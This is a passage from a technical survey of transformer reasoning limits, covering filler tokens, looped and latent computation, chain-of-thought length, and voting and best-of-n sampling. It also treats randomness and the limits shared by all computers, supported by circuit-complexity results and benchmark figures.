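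When each attention head reads only one position (hard attention), the limit is lower and does not depend on a conjecture. A single pass over the input and polynomially many filler dots can compute only functions in AC0, which excludes parity, so dots cannot replace the linear-length chain of thought that parity needs in this setting. A log-precision transformer can compute parity in a single pass, but filler may make it easier to learn. London and Kanade found that two-layer decoders learned parity with filler but apparently could not without it.

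### Filler in large language models

Pfau and colleagues note that two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common benchmarks with filler tokens and with an immediate answer. More recent models often benefit from filler, even without being trained to use it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports such gains, which are larger in smaller models.

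Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer math problems immediately after filler such as "1 2 3 …". On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler and 51.0% when the filler counted to 300. Counting to 3,000 brought no further gain (50.2%). With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it scored 90.6%.

Repeating the question worked about as well as filler for this model and better for some others. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when the prompt contained the question ten times.

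Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with filler that counted to 100. Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic with five to seven operations and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Other models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% and 98.5% on the two tasks without filler, which left almost no room for improvement. The researchers also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler through reinforcement learning and training on examples, but neither method produced a benefit that lasted at test time.

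Something other than extra computation may explain the gains from filler tokens. In one multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, and the improvement remained. The model could not have used those positions to work on that particular problem.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides better evidence of real computation. In one task, the model must find 3da − 79 from equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31.1% to 61.0%.

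Brauer and colleagues then converted the model's hidden vectors into token probabilities to see which values they contained. Without filler, the values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, all at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values followed the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give a single pass more positions to compute in, as the theory predicts.

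The model also used what it stored at the dots. Replacing the keys and values there with those from a question with a different intermediate value changed the answer in 34.7% of cases. In 6.4%, the model gave the other question's answer.

These tests show moderate gains on short calculations, well below what written reasoning achieves. None of them uses problems large enough that a single pass should fail, so they do not test the TC0 limit itself.

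### Why a few loops go a long way

A looped transformer can track shuffles and solve reachability with about log n repetitions. For shuffles, each repetition can do one round of pairwise merging. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use this idea to build a transformer that recognises any given regular language. It repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine final layers. The weights are the same for every n, and the construction needs no filler tokens.

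Paths in a graph can double in the same way. Let Rₗ(i, j) mean that there is a path of at most 2ˡ arrows from node i to node j. Then

Rₗ₊₁(i, j) holds exactly when some node k has both Rₗ(i, k) and Rₗ(k, j).

Suppose a graph has the arrows 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. After one round, the model has computed that node 1 reaches node 3 and that node 3 reaches node 5. After two rounds, it has computed that node 1 reaches node 5. On a graph of 1,024 nodes, ten rounds are enough, while marking nodes one arrow at a time can take 1,023.

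Reachability does need filler, however. The construction uses one filler token for every combination of i, k and j, or n³ in total. For 1,024 nodes, that is more than a billion positions, so the construction needs enormous width to keep the number of rounds small.

The same results apply to ordinary transformers on inputs of limited size, because one can lay out the repeated layers as a normal stack. If the layers may differ, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 of them are enough for a regular language on inputs of length n. A suitable model with 77 layers could therefore track 262,144 shuffles without writing any intermediate steps.

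Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on A5 and measured the longest list of shuffles on which each kept at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the size of the vectors added only about seven shuffles. The numbers depend on the training set-up, since the eight-layer models of He and colleagues tracked about 110 shuffles, compared with the roughly 30 expected from this trend. In both experiments, depth mattered a great deal.

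Transformers can solve harder problems with more loops and polynomially many filler tokens. TCᵈ is the class of problems that majority circuits of polynomial size and depth O(logᵈ n) can solve, where logᵈ n means (log n)ᵈ. In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with O(logᵈ n) loops and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ.

The model first has to work out which circuit belongs to the input's length. It can do this with the reachability procedure, because any computation with logarithmic memory is a path through a graph of polynomially many possible memory states. The model then uses its loops to evaluate the circuit level by level, and the filler tokens hold the gate values.

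| Method | What it adds | Problems it can solve at log precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Width | Exactly TC0 |
| A chain of O(log n) tokens | Depth, with one token passed on per step | Only problems in TC0 |
| O(log n) loops | Depth at all positions | All regular languages, including A5 shuffles |
| O(logᵈ n) loops and polynomially many filler tokens | Depth and width | Exactly TCᵈ |
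| A chain of polynomial length | Depth, with one token passed on per step | Exactly P |

Together, the classes TCᵈ form the class NC, which most theorists believe is smaller than P. If they are right, some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, can be solved with a long enough chain of thought but not with logᵈ n loops, whatever the value of d.

### A computation graph, node by node or level by level

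Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two kinds of step by representing a task as a graph. Each node computes one value from the values of the nodes that point to it. Size and depth have the same meaning as for circuits, with nodes in place of gates. Consider the expression

(2 + 3) × (7 − 3) + (8 − 6) × (1 + 4).

It has seven operations on three levels. A written chain computes one operation per token, while hidden iteration can compute a whole level at once:

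| Step | Written chain | Hidden iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5, 4, 2, 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20, 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | |
| 5 | 20 | |
| 6 | 10 | |
| 7 | 30 | |

As a balanced expression gets longer, its number of operations grows much faster than its number of levels. With 1,024 numbers, it has 1,023 operations but only ten levels. In other tasks, such as squaring a number repeatedly in the usual way, every operation needs the result of the one before. The graph is then as deep as it is large, and following it takes as many hidden iterations as written tokens.

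Hidden iteration also needs a larger model. In Xu and Sato's construction, the vectors must have room for all the nodes of the graph, so the parameter count grows in proportion to the graph's size. A written chain of thought does not need this space because it stores its results in the text. Both constructions allow a different model for each input length.

A loop and a written token also involve different amounts of computation. If a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes a chain of the same length, each attention head makes about 2.1 million comparisons. Ten loops over just the input take about 5.2 million, but in ten sequential stages instead of more than a thousand. Xu and Sato argue that a loop takes about as long as generating a token, because token generation leaves most of the hardware idle while stored data is fetched.

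For chains of logᵏ n tokens, they derive a limit from the fact that O(log n) tokens stay within TC0. One can divide the chain into logᵏ⁻¹ n blocks of log n tokens each. A shallow circuit can simulate each block, and connecting these circuits in sequence gives a circuit for TCᵏ⁻¹. The same number of loops gives TCᵏ:

chains of logᵏ n tokens ⊆ TCᵏ⁻¹, loops repeated logᵏ n times = TCᵏ.

Nobody has proved that TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, but if they do, hidden iteration solves strictly more problems than a chain of thought in the same number of steps. The theorem assumes log precision and vectors whose size can grow polynomially with n. It also holds for Coconut, a form of latent thought in which the model's last hidden vector becomes its next input.

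This advantage disappears with polynomially many steps, because both methods can then evaluate any circuit of polynomial size. The comparison also assumes that the model never chooses its tokens at random. Random choices would allow chains of thought to do things that hidden iteration apparently cannot.

### Do trained models benefit from more hidden steps?

Xu and Sato trained looped transformers and models with a chain of thought on four tasks, including a word problem with 64 elements, reachability on graphs with 32 nodes, and edit distance, which is the minimum cost of changing one string into another.

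| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 chain steps | 64 chain steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Reachability | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

On the word problem, six loops (exactly log₂ 64) were enough. For arithmetic and reachability, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew roughly as log n. The shorter chains are at some disadvantage in this comparison because the researchers made them by removing steps from a complete solution, and such chains are often hard for models to learn. On edit distance, the longest chain still did better than eight loops.

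Interest in loops has grown since models with several billion parameters performed well with them, according to *Inside the Loop* (2026). But small experiments suggest that a model given more loops won't necessarily use them properly. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a looped transformer that ran once for every S5 shuffle, far more often than log n. It was exactly right on 68.2% of lists of 40 shuffles, a length within its training range, and on none of the lists of 1,000. With one loop for every eight shuffles, it was right on at most 14.4% of lists of 40. Six loops can in principle handle 40 shuffles by merging them, so the model had not learned a reliable procedure.

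Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined the internal computations of two kinds of looped transformer. The models had to start at one entry in a graph of facts and follow a list of relations to another. They trained on lists of at most 11 relations, with only the final answer as a target.

One kind kept the current entry at the answer position and applied the next relation in each loop. The other moved the current entry along the list of relations by one or two positions per loop. Both worked on somewhat longer lists but became unreliable on much longer ones. Their hidden states deteriorated, and they seldom corrected a mistake.

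An intervention on the second kind shows this weakening. Liang and colleagues gave it questions with 14 relations and replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from a question that had a different starting point. When they replaced the state at position 5, the next entry followed from the new state in 90.6% of cases. At position 12, just beyond the training range, the rate fell to 56.25%.

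Trained models predicted further ahead with written steps in Rodkin, Orel and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2026). The task uses a row of 20 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A hidden rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of the two cells on either side. The model sees ten successive rows and must work out the rule and predict the row k steps later.

A four-layer transformer scored 95% at k = 1, 40% at k = 2 and less than 25% at k = 3 and 4. Rodkin and colleagues then let the model repeat its layers until a learned signal stopped it, which helped at k = 2 but not at higher k. The model succeeded at k = 3 when it was trained with reinforcement learning and could write intermediate tokens. When it was trained on complete written solutions, it scored above 90% up to k = 4.

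The last comparison favours the chain-of-thought model, since only that model had learned to write the intermediate rows one after another. Giving the looped model those rows as training targets improved it, but it still did worse than the chain-of-thought model. The experiment also covered only four steps, so it is better evidence of how hard hidden steps are to train than of their ultimate limit.

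Extra hidden steps can make answers worse. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, studied small language models that take a preset number of hidden steps before answering arithmetic questions. Many reached the right answer early, then changed to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to decide when to stop by estimating how much progress remained. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of word problems from 71.7% to 78.9%. Across the models and problem sets, it reduced the number of hidden steps by up to 29%.

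### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models also combine width and depth. They start with an answer of blank positions, and in each round they process all positions at once and fill in some of the blanks. Width is the number of positions and depth is set by the number of rounds. Xu and Sato suggest extending their comparison to these models, which work in parallel and also choose tokens at random.

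A diffusion model that runs for a constant number of rounds still amounts to a shallow circuit, just as a constant number of passes does. If it fills in one position per round, it takes as many sequential steps as a chain of thought. Filling in many positions per round is faster, but tokens chosen in the same round can't depend on one another. A diffusion model with only two or three rounds to fill in the order of the cups after each of three thousand shuffles would therefore face much the same difficulty as a model limited to a single pass.

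## What does drawing many samples add?

Sampling runs the model several times on the same question, whereas filler tokens and loops add computation to a single run. The answers can differ because models usually choose their tokens at random. The software can return the most common answer (self-consistency), or score the answers with a checker and return the best (best-of-n). Random choices can also be part of the calculation within one chain, much as a pollster estimates a total from a random sample.

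### Why a vote adds no depth

Suppose a model answers in a single pass and the software takes a vote over k answers. A shallow circuit can compute the token probabilities and use random input bits to choose a token. Running k copies of this circuit side by side gives a combined circuit that is k times as large but no deeper. Counting the votes adds a few layers of majority gates. If k is polynomial in n, the result is still a shallow circuit, though it uses random bits.

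*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard argument to show that the random bits do not help either. If the circuit is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/n on every input, repeating it polynomially many times and taking the majority can reduce the chance of error on each input to below 1 in 2ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, at least one choice of random bits must give the right answer on all of them. Building that choice into the circuit gives an ordinary TC0 circuit.

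Mirtaheri and colleagues apply this to undirected graphs, whose connections go both ways. A starting node is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model has to identify which. It can do this by searching the graph in a chain of polynomial length. But if TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, as most theorists believe, a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length fails on some graphs. For infinitely many sizes n, there is a graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n. The theorem concerns the hardest graphs, so voting could still work on most others.

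The same limit applies to chains of O(log n) tokens. Once the random bits are fixed, only one chain is possible. A shallow circuit can find it by checking all candidates in parallel, as in the proof by Li and colleagues.

For A5 shuffles, the limit also holds on typical inputs, because the upper bound that He and colleagues derive covers every shallow circuit with random bits. If a single pass can only guess the final order of the cups, each of the 60 orders gets about 16,700 of a million votes, with random fluctuations of around 130, so the order with the most votes is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

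### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

With a perfect checker, one right answer among the samples is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.01, it takes 459 samples to reach 99%. When p is small, the number needed for 99% is about 4.6/p.

That is feasible at p = 0.01 but quickly becomes infeasible if p shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. A random guess at a 100-bit solution is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a 99% chance of finding it would take about 6 × 10³⁰ guesses, or about 180 trillion years at a billion guesses per second. The chance of success can also shrink exponentially with the length of a procedure. If a model applies each cup shuffle correctly 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, its chain is right 4.9% of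 the time for 300 shuffles but only about 8 times in 10¹⁴ for 3,000. Repeating the whole chain is then impractical, although checking or voting on individual steps may help.

The checker also has to be feasible. Checking a proposed group of mutual friends takes far less work than finding one, but checking a proposed order of the cups means working through the shuffles again. If a shallow circuit could do this check, it could test all 60 orders in parallel and so solve the word problem. For this task, the checker therefore has to do the sequential computation that single-pass samples lack.

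Researchers often report coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. High coverage is weak evidence of ability on tasks with few possible answers, because random guessing can also achieve it. For A5, 275 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right order.

Coverage also grows more slowly than the formula gives for a benchmark's average success rate, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.02 per attempt and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 0.01, for which the formula gives 99% coverage after 459 samples per problem, but actual coverage is about 50%.

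### When the most common answer is wrong

Without a checker, more votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over 1,000 samples is then right less than 1% of the time. With the cups, this could happen if many chains misread a shuffle in the same way. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer.

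How quickly the vote settles depends on the size of the lead. Let γ be the difference in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up, and let m be the number of possible answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over K independent samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2).

The proof starts with the leader and one rival. Each sample changes the leader's margin over that rival by +1, −1 or 0 votes, and the average change is at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance that the margin is gone after K samples is at most e^(−Kγ²/2). Adding up these chances for all m − 1 rivals gives the bound.

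Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare voting with best-of-n. They define Δ as the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, and assume that Δ is positive and that the checker gives its highest score only to the right answer. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

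2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples for a vote, or 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ samples for best-of-n.

They also show that with fewer than about 1/Δ² and 1/Δ samples respectively, each method fails with constant probability in some cases. The square arises because the right answer's expected lead after n samples is nΔ votes, while random fluctuations are of order √n. The lead exceeds the fluctuations only when n is larger than about 1/Δ².

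With a perfect checker, what matters is how often the right answer appears, and its nearest rival is irrelevant. The bound for best-of-n can therefore be much too pessimistic, as a question with only two possible answers shows:

| Probability of the right answer | Δ | Votes sufficient for 99% | Samples needed for 99% with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 231 | 6 |
| 0.505 | 0.01 | 92,104 | 7 |
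| 0.40 | −0.20 | No number is enough | 10 |

By the first theorem, if a single-pass model's right answer for the cups led by at least 1/n on every list of A5 shuffles, polynomially many votes would always find it, and TC0 would equal NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then on some lists the lead must be smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, or negative.

In practice, the vote's accuracy levels off well below coverage. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on MATH-500. A single answer was right about 27% of the time and coverage reached 88%, but the vote stopped improving at about 45% after roughly 64 samples. More than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong, where the right answer won because the wrong ones were scattered. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama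 model reached 100% coverage with 10,000 samples per problem, while the vote reached 87%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Average accuracy can still rise, because the gains on the other problems can be larger than the losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a problem that a model solves 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 60 points on one where the right answer is the most common, at 40% of samples.

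Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model were identical rose from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.49 with it. This chance increased in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects on voting, which means taking the most common answer, roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode. Giving more weight to confident answers did not beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model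 and benchmark tested.

### One long chain against many short ones

The theorem about graphs compares chains of constant length with chains of polynomial length. To study lengths in between, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model of search, the vertex query model. The algorithm is initially given only the names of the starting node and the two targets. Each query reveals one node's neighbours, and the number of queries represents the length of the chain.

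In the simplest case, the graph consists of two separate paths, each with L nodes. Following the path from the starting node takes at most L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any algorithm is right exactly half the time, because it always leaves a gap at the same place in both paths, and its queries don't determine which ends belong together. Voting over any number of such attempts does not improve accuracy.

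Bridge graphs show an exponential trade-off between the number of queries and the chance of success. A bridge graph has d junctions in a row, and two routes lead from each junction to the next, a short one of l steps and a long one of 2l. The algorithm has to explore outwards from the starting node, and the two routes are indistinguishable for the first l steps. At each junction it therefore has at best an even chance of needing only l queries, and otherwise needs at least 2l. About 2ld queries are enough to succeed with high probability. With noticeably fewer than 1.5ld, the chance of reaching the target shrinks exponentially as d grows.

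For example, let d = 20 and l = 10. A search limited to 240 queries succeeds only if it guesses wrong at no more than four of the 20 junctions, which happens with a probability of about 0.6%. With twice as many junctions and twice the limit, the probability is 0.009%. If the algorithm guesses between the two targets whenever its search fails, Δ is also about 0.6% for 20 junctions. By the formulas above, a perfect checker would then need about 780 samples, and about 260,000 votes would be enough without one. A single search usually succeeds if it can make somewhat more than 400 queries.

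This exponential gap has been proved for the query model, not for transformers. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that transformers must search in this way. A transformer can look several steps ahead in one pass, and if it loops its layers about log n times and has enough filler tokens, it can solve reachability without a chain of thought.

Small trained transformers behaved much as the model predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer networks on bridge graphs that also had dead ends. Some learned to write the shortest path and others to write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then tries another. At d = 5, the search chains always reached the target, while the shortest-path chains almost never did. The networks trained on shortest paths apparently could not tell which route was short and guessed at each junction, since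 their success rate matched that of random guessing, 1/(3·4^(d−1)), or 1 in 768 at d = 5. Drawing more samples improved the results about as fast as the formula for independent attempts predicts. For any fixed total number of tokens, longer search chains worked better than a larger number of short ones.

Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar threshold on a bridge graph with 34 nodes. The researchers cut off each chain at various lengths and took votes over up to 64 chains. Below roughly a thousand tokens, the models were close to guessing and voting hardly helped. The models used some of those tokens to describe their approach before starting the search, so a model trained to be brief might need fewer. Once the chains were long enough, adding samples was a better use of tokens than lengthening the chains.

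A threshold of this kind may explain why comparisons on other tasks disagree. On long step-by-step procedures, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting gave only a small improvement when it used as many tokens as a chain of thought. In Sharma and Chopra's *The Sequential Edge* (2025), which tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks, attempts that built on earlier ones beat independent samples in 95.6% of configurations with the same number of tokens. But in *ParaThinker* (2025), a vote over 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens each was far more accurate than a single chain with the same total budget of about two million tokens. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise argues that asking an ordinary model to revise its answer often doesn't help, because the model keeps returning to the same answers.

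Extra length probably helps most until the chain has room for the whole procedure. Consistent with this, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer chains, but that among chains for the same question, the shorter ones were more often right.

One long chain also takes more computation than many short chains with the same total number of tokens. The number of attention comparisons grows with the square of a chain's length, so a single chain of about two million tokens needs 64 times as many comparisons as 64 chains of 32,000 tokens. The separate chains can also run at the same time.

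### Random choices within a chain

A probabilistic Turing machine can choose its next step at random from several options with fixed probabilities. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with a chain of thought can produce exactly the same probability distributions over output strings as these machines. As in the deterministic simulation, each token records one step of the machine. Sampling the token makes the random choice, and later forward passes take that token as input. Deleting the recorded steps at the end leaves the output string.

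Writing down a random choice can make a task much easier. Suppose a machine picks one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and then reports a series of tosses with that coin. A model imitating this machine can write down which coin it picked and read that before each toss. Without the note, it has to infer the coin from the results so far, and the correct probability of heads on the next toss can take infinitely many values as the series grows. A model with a fixed number of internal states cannot represent them all.

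Nowak and colleagues' construction uses hard attention and numbers whose length in bits grows logarithmically with the number of steps. They do not claim that training would find such a transformer.

Random choices probably don't expand the set of yes-or-no problems that a chain of polynomial length can solve. With random tokens, such a chain can solve every problem in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer quickly reduces the error, so the exact figure is unimportant. But as *Randomisation and Derandomisation in Descriptive Complexity Theory* (2011) notes, there are good reasons to believe that BPP equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time without randomness.

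The main reason is that a pseudorandom generator might replace the random bits. It stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that the algorithm cannot distinguish from true randomness. If the seed needs only O(log n) bits, there are only polynomially many seeds, so a deterministic algorithm can try them all and take the majority answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that such generators exist if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size.

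Randomness can still help a model of limited size. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) reports that trained transformers that use randomness significantly outperform deterministic ones on inputs chosen to make them fail.

The case for a real advantage is stronger when the task is to count solutions. The formula "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" is an OR of AND clauses, and five of the eight ways to assign true or false to its variables make it true. Finding one solution to a formula of this kind is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to count them all exactly. Testing random assignments does not work if solutions are rare. For example, a single clause that requires 100 variables to be true has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

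Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a better method in 1983. In the example, the first clause has four solutions and the second has two. Listing them together gives six entries, but the assignment with all three variables true appears twice. The algorithm picks one of the six entries at random and counts it only if no earlier clause has the same assignment as a solution. This happens 5/6 of the time, and multiplying 5/6 by 6 gives 5, the number of distinct solutions. With m clauses, the fraction is never below 1/m, so polynomially many samples give a good estimate.

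Such an algorithm is called a fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). For any ε and δ, its estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, and its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). An FPTAS is deterministic, and its estimate is always within that factor. Xu and Sato note that no FPTAS is known for counting the solutions of these formulas.

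Counting solutions is closely related to sampling them uniformly at random. Four of the five solutions in the example have x₁ true, so a uniform sampler must write "true" for x₁ with probability 4/5. Fixing x₁ leaves the same kind of problem with one fewer variable, a property called self-reducibility. For problems with this property, an efficient method for approximate counting gives one for approximate sampling, and vice versa.

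Xu and Sato use this to find an advantage of written chains over latent thought. In their comparison, a chain can make random choices throughout its reasoning, while latent thought is deterministic until it samples its output tokens. They assume that some self-reducible counting problem has an efficient randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) but no deterministic one (FPTAS). A chain with polynomially many steps can then approximate the counts, and therefore the right probability for each output token. Latent thought with polynomially many steps cannot, because that would give an FPTAS for the problem.

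That assumption may well be false. An approximate count can be found by repeatedly asking whether the count is clearly above or clearly below some threshold, and a randomised algorithm can answer these questions. If theorists could remove randomness from all problems of this form, including those where borderline inputs may get either answer, every FPRAS would yield an FPTAS. The pseudorandom generators that would make BPP equal to P would also make this possible. The separation also depends on the hidden steps having no access to randomness, because a looped transformer that received random bits with its input could run the same randomised algorithms.

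Voting can make unreliable chains accurate enough for such tasks. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) considers a model for which a fraction 1/2 + γ of the reasoning paths leads to a good estimate of the next token's probabilities. The software draws independent paths and takes the median estimate for each token. For γ = 0.1 and a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper's bound guarantees good estimates with 99% probability from about 1,060 paths.

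In their later experiments, Xu and Sato trained models to sample valid colourings of a graph, in which neighbouring nodes must have different colours. The chain-of-thought model came closer to a uniform distribution, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set of colourings. The chain-of-thought model was trained on written runs of a suitable algorithm, so its advantage may come partly from better training data.

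## Which limits remain however long the model reasons?

A longer chain of thought can overcome the limits of a single pass, but not the limits that apply to every computer. An ordinary computer can run a transformer, so no language model can solve a problem that no program can solve, however long its chain and however many samples it draws. Other problems are solvable but take too many steps, or need more room than the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can attend to at once.

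### Limits that every computer shares

The standard example of an unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The task is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a transformer always gave the right answer after a finite chain of thought. A programmer could then build a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses the transformer to determine whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the transformer predicted, so the transformer was wrong.

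A chain of thought can still identify a program that stops, by simulating it step by step and answering "yes" once it does. But if the program never stops, neither does the simulation, and no rule can determine in every case when the model should give up and answer "no".

Some researchers conclude from arguments like this that language models must sometimes hallucinate, that is, give false or nonsensical answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) mentions one such proof, based on the halting problem, but cautions that the practical implications of these arguments need careful discussion. The argument above guarantees one wrong answer, on an input designed to make one particular model fail, but does not show how often the model is wrong on inputs people actually use.

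Many NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, can be solved by trying every possibility, but this can take too many steps. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, for example, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments. No chain of polynomial length can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. If the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproven, is true, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables.

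For some games, the limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is larger than P by the time hierarchy theorem. Go, generalised to boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*). So no transformer with a chain of polynomial length can determine the winner from every position on every size of board.

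A task can also be out of reach because its answer is too long. There are more than a billion 30-bit strings, so listing them all takes about 32 billion symbols, even though each string is easy to produce.

Another limit is on which sequences a model can be prompted to produce. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵐ prompts of m tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token gives one output per prompt, so these prompts can elicit at most a fraction V^(m−ℓ) of all sequences of ℓ tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* proves that, beyond a critical length, the share of sequences that a transformer can produce for some prompt shrinks exponentially, even with unbounded context and computation time. This may help explain why models suddenly fail at copying long texts. The limit does not prevent a model from writing a long but regular answer, such as the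 list of all 30-bit strings in order.

### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models also fail at much more ordinary tasks. Their starting point is that one pass over N tokens, with vectors of d entries, takes about N²·d operations, whatever the text is about. When they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 17-token prompts, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or contained a small algebra problem.

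From this they derive a theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n < N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Their proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, under which a computer can solve more problems when given more time. Their examples include listing all strings of a given length and multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations with the schoolbook method.

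Sikka and Sikka make the same argument about checking. Suppose one agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, solves a problem that takes n³ operations, and a second agent has to verify the solution. They argue that verification would in general take n³ operations too, so the second agent must fail as well. Their example is confirming that a proposed route through n cities is the shortest, as in the travelling salesperson problem. Comparing it with every alternative means examining (n − 1)!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities.

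Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome these limits, for two reasons. Each token still comes from the same bounded operation, and the computation needed for a single step may be too complex for it. Models are also limited to far fewer reasoning tokens than many complex tasks require. Sikka and Sikka also cite Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments. They call their view intuitive and promise a more rigorous analysis in later work.

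### Does the bound survive a chain of thought?

A model runs one pass for every token it writes, so a bound on one pass does not limit its total work. The Llama model performed about 6.4 billion operations per token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would add at least 64 trillion operations to the original 109 billion.

Extra operations help only if each step is easy enough for one pass. In the Turing machine simulation by Merrill and Sabharwal, each pass only has to find the last symbol written to a cell and look up a rule, so a task that takes n³ machine steps needs O(n³) tokens. For n = 1,000, that could mean a billion tokens, which would take a lot of compute but is not impossible.

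The second reason is sound, but it describes a budget that a developer can raise, not a property of transformers. Whether the budget is large enough depends on the task. Sikka and Sikka themselves write that several language models working together can achieve more than one model can alone. A chain of thought is much the same, since it runs one model repeatedly on a growing text.

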